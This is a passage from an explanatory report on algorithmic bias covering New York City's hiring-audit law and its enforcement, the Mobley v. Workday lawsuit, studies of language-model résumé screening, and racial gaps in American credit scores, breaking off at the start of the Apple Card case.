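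Reports based on historical data often omitted how much of the data came from the employer that posted them. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for HireVue tools seemed to include results from the same analyses. The law's pooling provisions may allow this, but people applying to one of these companies can't learn from such an audit how that company treats applicants. The researchers also couldn't identify the type of job in 62% of the audits, which makes it impossible to check those audits for the pooling problem described above.

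An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. But 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, because the auditors had divided by some other group's rate. Ratios from different audits may therefore not be comparable.

### The State Comptroller's review and the city's reply

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller judged DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems.

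Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts audits under the law and produced the duplicated HireVue results. The 17 findings are potential violations and have not been proven. But DCWP drew its 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had already published audits. The review therefore could not find employers that had failed to publish a required audit, which is probably the more serious breach.

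DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers but received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also rarely know whether an employer uses a tool or how much weight it gives the score, which would make it hard for them to complain even if their calls reached DCWP. DCWP had arranged for the city's technology office to help with technical questions but did not consult it when assessing possible violations.

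DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because the department had few ways of finding such evidence. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified. The changes should therefore do more to improve how it handles the cases it hears about than to help it find others.

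DCWP's enforcement has since become more aggressive overall. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), a law firm's review from April, describes early actions over couriers' pay, hotel charges and employment agencies' fees, but none over hiring software. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November algorithmic decision-making was among the department's priorities and it had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is unclear whether DCWP fined anyone under Local Law 144 during 2026. New York City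 Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### A useful start or false assurance

The best argument for the law is that it produced new information. Researchers now have figures from 116 audits, including some unflattering to employers, and they could expose the use of random scores only because the law had made the audits public. The law has also given auditors a reason to develop their methods. Supporters of hiring software add that employers rarely examine hiring decisions made by people. One commenter on the draft rule argued that nobody can audit a recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios for decisions made by people alone, so an employer that abandons its software to avoid an audit may treat applicants less fairly.

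The opposing argument is that a weak audit can be worse than none if people mistake it for proof of fairness. News reports made this mistake when the law took effect, saying it required companies to prove that their software was free of racial and gender bias. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result green. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

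Pooled audits and audits based on test data seem to carry the greatest risk of false assurance, because they may reveal almost nothing about the employer that posts them. An audit of one employer's own applicants for one type of job is more useful, even with some data missing, because a very low ratio is a good reason to investigate, although a high ratio is much weaker evidence that the tool is fair. The claim that the law is a useful start also depends on somebody building on it, and the city hardly did so in the first two years.

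Several of the faults would be fairly easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits to a public collection, keep old audits available, use a standard format, identify the version of the tool and cover more protected groups. Requiring separate figures for each employer, based on the pass mark it uses, would address the problems with pooling and the median. These changes would not reveal employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt. To find them, the city would need a broader definition of the tools covered or inspectors who ask companies what software they use.

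*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the different approaches other states have taken so far. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants and employees about automated tools but not to commission bias audits. Courts there may still consider an employer's own bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated an employer's use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation if the effect is discriminatory, whether or not anyone has audited the tool.

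## The Workday lawsuit and tests of résumé-screening software

Applicants who suspect that hiring software is biased can also sue the company that supplies it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in a California federal court in February 2023, job seekers accuse Workday, a major supplier of recruitment software, of discriminating by race, sex, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings so far concern whom applicants can sue, who can join the case and what evidence each side must hand over.

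### Whether a software supplier can be liable

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the account of Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday since 2017 and has been rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His résumé mentions Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and his graduation in 1995, so software could infer his race and approximate age. Some employers also required personality tests, on which he says people with depression are likely to do worse.

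A hundred rejections are weak evidence of bias by themselves. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about 1 person in 2,700 would be rejected a hundred times in a row. With a 3% chance each time, about 1 in 21 would be. With so many applicants, some would have Mobley's record even if the software were fair. Besides the number of rejections, the court considered their speed, the range of jobs and the allegation that Workday trained its software on biased data, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

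Workday argued that American employment discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that a software company is neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. On 12 July 2024 she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She also agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview.

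Her reasoning depended on what employers delegate, regardless of whether a person or a program does the work. At the hearing she asked about a supplier that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier were not liable either, nobody would be. But under the ruling, a supplier is not an agent if its software only applies criteria the employer chose, as a spreadsheet does when it sorts applicants by age. The court was also assuming that the factual claims were true, as in the college advert case against Meta, so it decided only that Workday could be an agent.

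### Older applicants and the rulings of 2026

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI but not recommended. They are covered only if the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

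One tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The court said that a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, but left the two sides to work out whether a "good" one could. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period. Judge Lin replied that the number of people allegedly harmed did not justify keeping the case from them. The standard of proof was low, and the ruling's only consequence was a notice inviting people to join the case. In July 2025 she added applicants scored by HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before.

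The age claim survived another challenge on 6 March 2026. Workday argued that the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have accepted that reading, HR Dive (2026) reports, but Judge Lin rejected it. She later refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still end the age claim for reasons unrelated to how the software works.

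In the same March ruling, she dismissed the California claims and the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, who had not explained how the software could disadvantage people with physical disabilities. The plaintiffs then alleged that the software could use employment gaps and patterns of medical leave as proxies for illness. On 22 June she let the California and disability claims proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The California claims survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state, so applicants elsewhere may be able to use California law. She rejected an Asian American plaintiff's race claim only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

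Private lawsuits like this one have mattered more since September 2025, when, as Maatman and colleagues also describe, the EEOC told its staff to close all investigations based on disparate impact. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She said in January that evidence indicated the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and she will also have to consider whether they can represent so many people.

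### Workday's defence

Workday denies that its software discriminates. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer asked for, and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. It also says employers control the process and make the decisions.

The first argument answers a claim of intentional discrimination better than it answers the claims that remain. Suppose a job posting lists software that colleges began teaching five years ago. A skills match would favour recent graduates without using anyone's age. Whether that is lawful depends partly on whether the job requires the software. The second argument is stronger, because an employer that ignores a score can't harm anyone with it. In its November filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday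 extends this argument to oppose hearing the claims together. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison helps Workday's case less than it appears to, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever the software did.

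### What evidence would settle the case

To measure the software's effect on older applicants, an analyst would need records of everyone who applied, including people who got interviews. The records would have to show which features each employer had switched on, what score each person received, and what recruiters did with that score, because a "low" rating might lead to immediate rejection at one company and go unread at another.

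A useful comparison would be between interview rates before and after an employer switched the software on. Suppose the rates were as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants under 40 | 10% | 10% |
| Applicants aged 40 and over | 9% | 6% |

The gap widened from one percentage point to four, so the estimated effect of the software is three points. The original one-point gap has some other cause. The estimate would be wrong if the employer changed something else at the same time, such as the kind of job it advertised. Averaging over hundreds of employers would help, provided the analyst first compared rates within each employer. Pooling the data instead, as in New York's audits, could create a disparity or hide one.

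Applicants' ages are difficult to establish. Workday says that the data the two sides have exchanged does not include age, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse it or give an opinion on causation. The court suggested in 2025 that graduation years could serve as a proxy, but some plaintiffs had left signs of their age off their applications, and older applicants who do this may fare differently from those who don't. The plaintiffs can show a disparate impact without proving that each person was qualified, but an analyst who ignores qualifications can't tell whether the software disadvantages older people or whether they apply for less suitable jobs.

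The plaintiffs cannot get much of the best evidence. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood recommend that other companies arrange their testing in the same way. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no right to obtain it on demand. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce the records about its own workforce that it keeps for federal equality regulators, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

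### Résumés that differ only in the name

Researchers avoid most of these problems in the laboratory by giving a language model the same résumé under different names. But this test detects only whether the model responds to a sign of race or sex. It would miss skills matching that favours recent graduates, the kind of effect at issue in the remaining claims against Workday.

The best-known early test is Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). It used three embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts. The researchers put names associated with Black and white men and women on more than 500 résumés from nine occupations. They then ranked the résumés by their similarity to job descriptions, commonly calculated as

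similarity = (r · d) ÷ (|r| × |d|)

where r and d are the lists of numbers for the résumé and the job description. A new name changes r slightly, which can move the résumé up or down the ranking. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%. These figures count statistical comparisons, not applicants, so they don't show how many people would lose an interview.

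Later tests of chatbots have often found a bias in favour of women instead. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomised details. The models scored women higher than comparable men but scored Black men lower. These differences would change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions, and they chose the woman about 57% of the time.

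The direction of racial bias can also reverse. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that where models showed a bias, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. But the 2026 experiments on salary advice found a bias against women, so a model can apparently favour women as candidates and also suggest lower salaries for them.

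### Why the results change

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of model. An embedding model measures how closely two texts match, including any names in them. Developers train chatbots further to give acceptable answers, and this training may have overcorrected for old stereotypes, although none of these studies establishes that. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a result from 2025 may not apply to the model an employer uses now.

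The design of the prompt also affects the results. Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed once they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In Rozado's study, the preference for women nearly disappeared when the models rated each résumé separately. The models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt, so always listing the woman first would have made the preference for women look larger than it was.

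The size of a disparity also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a model lowers one group's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the employer interviews the top half of the other group, the impact ratio is 0.92. If it interviews only the top tenth, the ratio is 0.84, even though the scores are the same. Results can differ between jobs for this reason, and because models may associate some occupations with men and others with women.

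Removing names might not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from details such as the college a candidate had attended, and that the bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. Mobley's degree from Morehouse is one such detail. The finding makes his theory more plausible, but these studies did not test Workday's software. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills before comparing them, so a name or a college may have no effect on its rating.

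### What people do with a biased recommendation

Leaving the final decision to a recruiter, as employers often say they do, protects applicants only if the recruiter notices and corrects biased recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI advice. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the advice favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time, whichever race it favoured. When people took a test of unconscious associations beforehand, they chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job 13% more often.

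The participants had no stake in the hire, and professional recruiters might be more careful. But Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment with 181 recruiters, found that those with better AI made less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with worse AI. Similarly, in the Danish study of Jobindex, candidate lists became more balanced when recruiters spent more effort on the CVs. An employer that says a person reviews every application should therefore be able to say how often that person disagrees with the software.

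### Following real applicants

A few experiments have followed real applicants through hiring, so they measure outcomes as well as scores. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment at a company that used an algorithm to screen applicants for technical jobs. Some applicants the algorithm rated highly were randomly chosen to go straight to an interview, while human screeners decided whether to interview the others. Candidates the algorithm would interview but the screeners would not were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer. Those the company hired were also more productive. Many of these candidates had unusual backgrounds, such as a degree from a less prestigious college or no referral from an employee. The algorithm was trained on the company's past decisions, which shows that such training doesn't always reproduce recruiters'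 preferences.

Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) studied interviews instead of résumés. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines, to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Recruiters made all the hiring decisions. With AI interviews, offers rose by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18% and the number still there after 30 days by 17%. Applicants also reported gender discrimination about half as often. Their reports help show how they experienced the interviews, but do not measure whether equally able men and women had the same chance of an offer.

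Both experiments tested whether software helped an employer hire, and a tool can do that while disadvantaging a protected group. Job performance can also be measured only for the people who were hired, a problem known as selective labels. But employers could use the same method to test for a disparity. A company could hide the résumé scores from recruiters for a random half of its vacancies, then compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews with and without the scores.

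## Whether American credit scores are biased

Lenders usually know more than employers about how their past decisions turned out, because credit files record missed payments. Researchers have used these files to test whether American credit scores are biased, and the two main tests give opposite answers. Black borrowers later miss payments more often than white borrowers with the same score, but Black borrowers who keep up with their payments start with lower scores than white borrowers who do the same.

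### What a credit score predicts

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years. The main American scores, FICO and VantageScore, run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk. Both use the files that three credit bureaus (Experian, Equifax and TransUnion) keep on most adults. A file lists a person's loans and cards, balances, late payments, bankruptcies, recent applications for credit, and unpaid bills sent to debt collectors. The formulas are secret, but the scoring companies must name the most important factors. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) lists these factors with their published weights: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for the length of the credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of loan types.

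Federal law bars scoring companies from using race, sex, religion or marital status, which would be disparate treatment. They can't use income, age or address either. Except for mortgages, the law also generally stops lenders from asking applicants their race, so researchers have often had to estimate it.

A low score makes credit much harder to get. After adjusting for age and area, Albanesi and Vamossy found that 38% of people with "subprime" scores (500 to 600) had a credit card, compared with 80% of those with "prime" scores (661 to 780). Among people who had recently applied for a card, 17% of the subprime group and 34% of the prime group got one.

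### Gaps by race, parents' income and hometown

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked the credit files of more than 25 million people to census answers and tax returns, so they did not have to guess people's race. A credit bureau and the Census Bureau scrambled Social Security numbers in the same secret way so that they could match the records without revealing anyone's identity to the researchers. The larger sample covers people born between 1978 and 1985 and includes their parents' incomes, and a smaller one covers 1% of people of all ages. For each person, the researchers had a credit file and a VantageScore 4.0 score every four years from 2004 to 2020.

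In 2020 the average credit score was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people. The medians were further apart, at 743 and 604, so the median score for Black people was barely above the subprime range. A lack of credit files doesn't explain the gaps. By age 30, 91% of Americans have a file, including 94% of Black Americans, and Black 30-year-olds have about 10 accounts on average, compared with 11 for white 30-year-olds.

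People whose parents were in the poorest fifth averaged 630, and those whose parents were in the richest fifth averaged 740. Parental income doesn't account for the racial gap, since Black people scored 75 points lower on average than white people whose parents had the same income rank. White people from low-income families averaged 719 if they grew up in Brooklyn and 629 if they grew up in Indianapolis. Men and women had almost identical scores.

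Late payments and delinquencies statistically explain about 65% of the racial gap in credit scores, on top of the 12% explained by whether someone else, often a parent, had added the person to a credit card. Delinquency usually starts with small debts. Among 30-year-olds, the most common serious delinquencies are unpaid bills sent to collectors, mainly for phone, television, gas and electricity. People with such debts owe about $1,000 on average.

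### Two tests of the same score

Bakker and colleagues tested the scores for both calibration and error-rate balance, which they call "balance".

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in 2020 | 719 | 621 | 670 | 746 |
| Fell 90 days behind in the four years before age 30 | 36% | 73% | 50% | 20% |
| Calibration: people with a score of 650 in 2016 who fell 90 days behind by 2020 | 47% | 61% | 52% | 39% |
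| Balance: average 2016 score of people who did not fall 90 days behind by 2020 | 735 | 660 | 699 | 752 |

Black borrowers with a score of 650 were 14 percentage points more likely to fall behind than white borrowers with the same score. The score therefore understates the difference in risk, and by this test it errs in Black borrowers' favour. The same happens with class. At 650, 54% of people with parents in the poorest fifth fell behind, compared with 43% of those with parents in the richest fifth. The error is largest for people in their early to mid twenties, whose missed payments have not yet fully affected their scores. It shrinks by age 30 but never disappears.

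The researchers measured missed payments over four years, although VantageScore 4.0 predicts them over two. This difference doesn't seem to explain the result, because they found broadly similar patterns over other periods. They also built their own model from the same credit files, and it had the same miscalibration. They conclude that the problem comes from the information in credit files rather than from one company's formula.

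VantageScore's own 2022 study had found no such bias, but it estimated race from the make-up of each ZIP code. When Bakker and colleagues used ZIP codes instead of people's census answers, they reproduced the company's result. One reason is that ZIP codes are racially mixed. If Black and white borrowers had the delinquency rates in the table, the rates at a score of 650 would be about 57% in areas that are 70% Black and 30% white, and 48% in areas that are 10% Black and 90% white. A 14-point gap between the races would then look like one of about 8 points. As with Meta's estimates of its users' race, errors in estimating race make the groups look more alike than they are. Mixing alone would not hide the gap completely, so people of the same race probably also differ between areas.

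The balance test gives the opposite result. Black people who did not fall 90 days behind between 2016 and 2020 had started with scores 75 points lower than those of white people who also kept up. Some of them had missed payments before 2016, which would fairly lower a score. A stricter comparison covers only people with spotless records both before and after. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, gives figures from an earlier version of the research. Among 25-year-olds with spotless records, Black people scored more than 30 points lower than white people, and the gap shrank by more than half by middle age. The two groups' files must differ in other ways, such as the age of their accounts or how much of their credit limits they use.

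Both results are correct, as in the dispute over COMPAS, because the groups have different base rates.

### Why repayment differs

Bakker and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to credit is the difference in missed payments, not the scoring algorithm. Income accounts for only about 15% of the 37-point gap in repayment between Black and white people in their sample. The average Black person was 16 income percentiles below the average white person. Each additional percentile goes with a fall of 0.35 percentage points in the chance of a serious delinquency, so the income difference accounts for about 5.5 points of the gap. Detailed measures of income and wealth together explain at most about a third of it. Large gaps remain even among people who earned more than $300,000 every year for five years.

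The researchers instead point to where people grew up. They followed children whose families moved between counties and found that those who spent longer in a county where people tended to repay their debts were more likely to repay as adults. Each extra year in a county where people were one percentage point less likely to fall behind reduced the child's later risk of falling behind by about 0.02 percentage points. Comparing siblings, who moved at the same time but at different ages, gave nearly the same result. The researchers estimate that childhood exposure causes about half the difference in repayment between hometowns, and that little of this effect comes from higher earnings.

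The researchers have weaker evidence on how childhood surroundings have this effect. Knowledge of interest and inflation explains very little, and they suggest that children may learn financial habits from the people around them. The study of movers is also strongest on differences between places. The researchers describe its extension to race as suggestive, so it doesn't establish that childhood surroundings cause half the racial gap. The calibration results also don't rule out discrimination by lenders, who may treat two applicants with the same score differently.

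### Noisier scores for some borrowers

A score can also be less reliable for one group than for another. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used TransUnion files on 50 million people, linked to property and demographic records, to test how well VantageScore 3.0 separated mortgage applicants who later defaulted from those who did not. They measured this with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen good payer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

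Blattner and Nelson found that the gap in accuracy came mainly from the information in people's credit files. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Past defaults also made the future harder to predict. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Blattner explained that one default several years ago may be of little use in predicting a person's future, yet it can badly damage the score of someone with a short history. Another possible cause of the gap is that scoring companies can't use race, so they have to fit one formula to everybody. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training separate models for each group, and then by giving both groups equal weight in training, but neither change made much difference.

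Thin credit files, past defaults and a narrow mix of loans together explained about half of the accuracy gap. Most of the rest appeared among people who had never defaulted, possibly because minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which make a first default harder to predict. Adding data on payday loans didn't help.

Noise can make a score miscalibrated even if its errors average zero in every group. If true risk and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a person's true standing is

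estimate = group average + r × (score − group average)

where r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in risk. Suppose r is 0.8 and two groups average 720 and 620. A score of 650 then corresponds to a true standing of 664 in the first group and 644 in the second. People who score well below their group's average have often had bad luck with the score, and people who score above it have often had good luck. Blattner and Nelson's simulations showed the same effect, so the calibration gap doesn't require anyone to have favoured Black borrowers.

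To estimate the effects of the noise, they built a model of mortgage lenders who see a credit score and some other information about each applicant. In this model, the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would raise the minority approval rate by eight percentage points, closing about half the approval gap. It would also close about half the gap in misallocation (good applicants refused and bad ones approved). For low-income applicants, the approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders with better information would also refuse some applicants they now approve by mistake.

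These figures are model estimates, not results from a real change in scoring. The study also inferred race from names and addresses, and it put all minorities in one group even though Bakker and colleagues found that Asian Americans have higher average scores than white Americans.

### Whether a better algorithm would help

Albanesi and Vamossy are more optimistic about algorithms. They trained a machine-learning model on Experian files from a national sample of a million households, using the same kinds of information as a conventional score. To make the test realistic, they used one quarter's data for training and data from two years later for testing. The model's AUC averaged about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a widely used credit score.

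They sorted borrowers into five risk bands, from "deep subprime" to "super prime", and found that the conventional score put 41% of people in a different band than the model did. They call these people misclassified. Disagreement alone doesn't prove the model right, but later defaults mostly support it. For example, 44% of people with subprime scores defaulted, but only 17% of those the model moved up to "near prime" did.

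The model ranked young and low-income borrowers higher than the conventional score did, and usually minority borrowers too, particularly those who didn't default. It gave more weight to how much people owed and less to how long they had used credit, which helps people with short histories. Its accuracy gains were also largest for these groups. Albanesi and Vamossy conclude that a better algorithm can partly overcome poor data, contrary to Blattner and Nelson.

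Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants and tested whether fitting the formula separately to each group would close the gap in accuracy. Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit file and tested whether a more complex model would beat an existing score. A new model can improve accuracy for everyone and still be less accurate for people with thin files than for others. Albanesi and Vamossy also did not impose the restrictions that scoring companies use to keep results easy to explain, so a commercial version might improve accuracy less. An earlier mortgage study by Andreas Fuster and colleagues found that machine learning made Black and Hispanic borrowers worse off relative to white and Asian ones, so the benefit to minorities isn't certain.

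### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lenders find out whether applicants repay only when they approve the loan. This problem, called selective labels, can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and all of them have the same credit score. The lender also looks at their savings, which the analyst can't see.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
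| Approved and repaid | 68 | 36 |
| Repayment rate among borrowers | 85% | 90% |
| Rate among all applicants, if half of those refused would have repaid | 78% | 66% |
| Rate among all applicants, if everyone refused would have repaid | 88% | 96% |

The lender's records can't show which group is riskier as a whole. Borrowers in group B repay more often than those in group A, which may suggest that the score is too harsh on B, but the lender approved only the 40 strongest applicants from B. Group B is riskier than group A if half of the people the lender refused would have repaid, and safer if all of them would have.

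A score can also affect the outcome it predicts. A $10,000 loan over three years costs about $313 a month at 8% interest and $398 at 25%. A borrower who can spare $350 a month will repay the first loan and fall behind on the second. If a low score led to the higher rate, the missed payments will make the score look accurate. A refusal can do similar damage by leaving someone without money for an urgent bill. The refusal also keeps their credit file thin, so the next score is no more reliable than the last.

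Bakker and colleagues partly avoid the problem of refusals because they count missed payments on any account, and nearly everyone has some accounts. They also point out that phone and utility companies offer fairly standard terms, so worse terms probably don't explain most of the early delinquencies. But they did not measure how much the score itself affects repayment, and they could not observe how people would have handled mortgages they never got.

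Lenders call estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid "reject inference". The simplest approach is to ignore refused applicants, which assumes that they would have behaved like approved ones with similar records. Blattner and Nelson instead checked whether people refused a mortgage later defaulted on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan. Over 90% of applicants had at least one other credit product, and among approved applicants, defaults on other loans were closely related to defaults on mortgages. The method assumes that this relationship also holds for refused applicants, and it could fail if they would have kept paying the mortgage while defaulting on the card.

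Another approach is to study marginal borrowers, the applicants who only just got a loan. Banks lend more freely shortly before regulators examine their record of serving local communities. If a bank makes 10 extra loans then and sees three extra defaults, about 30% of the marginal borrowers defaulted. This assumes that the examination affects defaults only through the extra lending. Using this method, Blattner and Nelson found default rates of 6.9% for marginal minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, so the lenders seemed to hold both groups to about the same standard. The score could still be miscalibrated, because lenders also use other information. The method also provides little evidence about applicants far below the cut-off.

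Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a British high-cost lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners almost at random. Some applicants therefore got loans only because their examiner was lenient. If immigrants among these marginal borrowers bring in more profit than the others, the lender has been stricter with immigrants. They found bias against immigrants and older people when they measured long-run profit, but not when they used the short-run measure by which the firm judged its examiners. A lender could therefore solve the problem of missing outcomes and still miss the bias by measuring the wrong outcome.

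### Which test should count

The calibration and balance tests require opposite changes to the scores. Bakker and colleagues estimate that a score that used race to improve its predictions would widen the gap between Black and white Americans from about 100 points to about 130. That would improve calibration, but Black people who pay every bill would lose points because of how other Black people behave. Raising Black borrowers' scores to improve balance would increase the calibration error. Either change would use race in the score, which the law forbids.

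The case for calibration is that lenders need to know what a score means. If a score understates some people's risk, lenders lose money, and borrowers who can't repay end up with debts and a damaged credit record. Bakker and colleagues lean this way. They conclude that changing the scoring system is unlikely to close the gaps in credit, and they favour help during childhood and early adulthood, such as financial coaching.

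Error-rate balance matters more to someone who has never missed a payment and wants to know why their score is lower than those of others with the same record. Even if scores are calibrated, that person's can be lower because their file is short or because of the habits of people with similar files. The findings on childhood also weaken the idea that a low score is simply deserved, since nobody chooses where they grow up.

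In *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia propose combining machine learning with explicit fairness goals, which would at least make the choice of goals visible.

Better data could help lenders recognise more good payers, but it would not necessarily narrow the gap in scores. Bakker and colleagues cite mortgage research that found adding more account information would widen the gap between Black and white borrowers. In their own data, linking 25 million files made both errors clearer but did not establish which is worse. Blattner and Nelson avoid choosing between the tests by counting wrongly refused and wrongly approved applicants, but what they count as a mistake depends on the lender's profit. Someone still has to decide how many bad loans are worth accepting to avoid refusing one person who would have repaid.

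## Two lenders examined: Apple Card and Upstart

Lenders usually consider more than a credit score, and outsiders have examined the whole decision at two American lending businesses. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card after complaints that it gave women lower credit limits. The regulator compared men and women with similar credit records and found no unlawful discrimination. The law firm Relman Colfax tested the model used by Upstart, an online lending platform. It first compared all applicants, whatever their credit records, and found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white ones.

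### The Apple Card complaint

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs made the lending decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share what they earn. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple then described a similar experience, and within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

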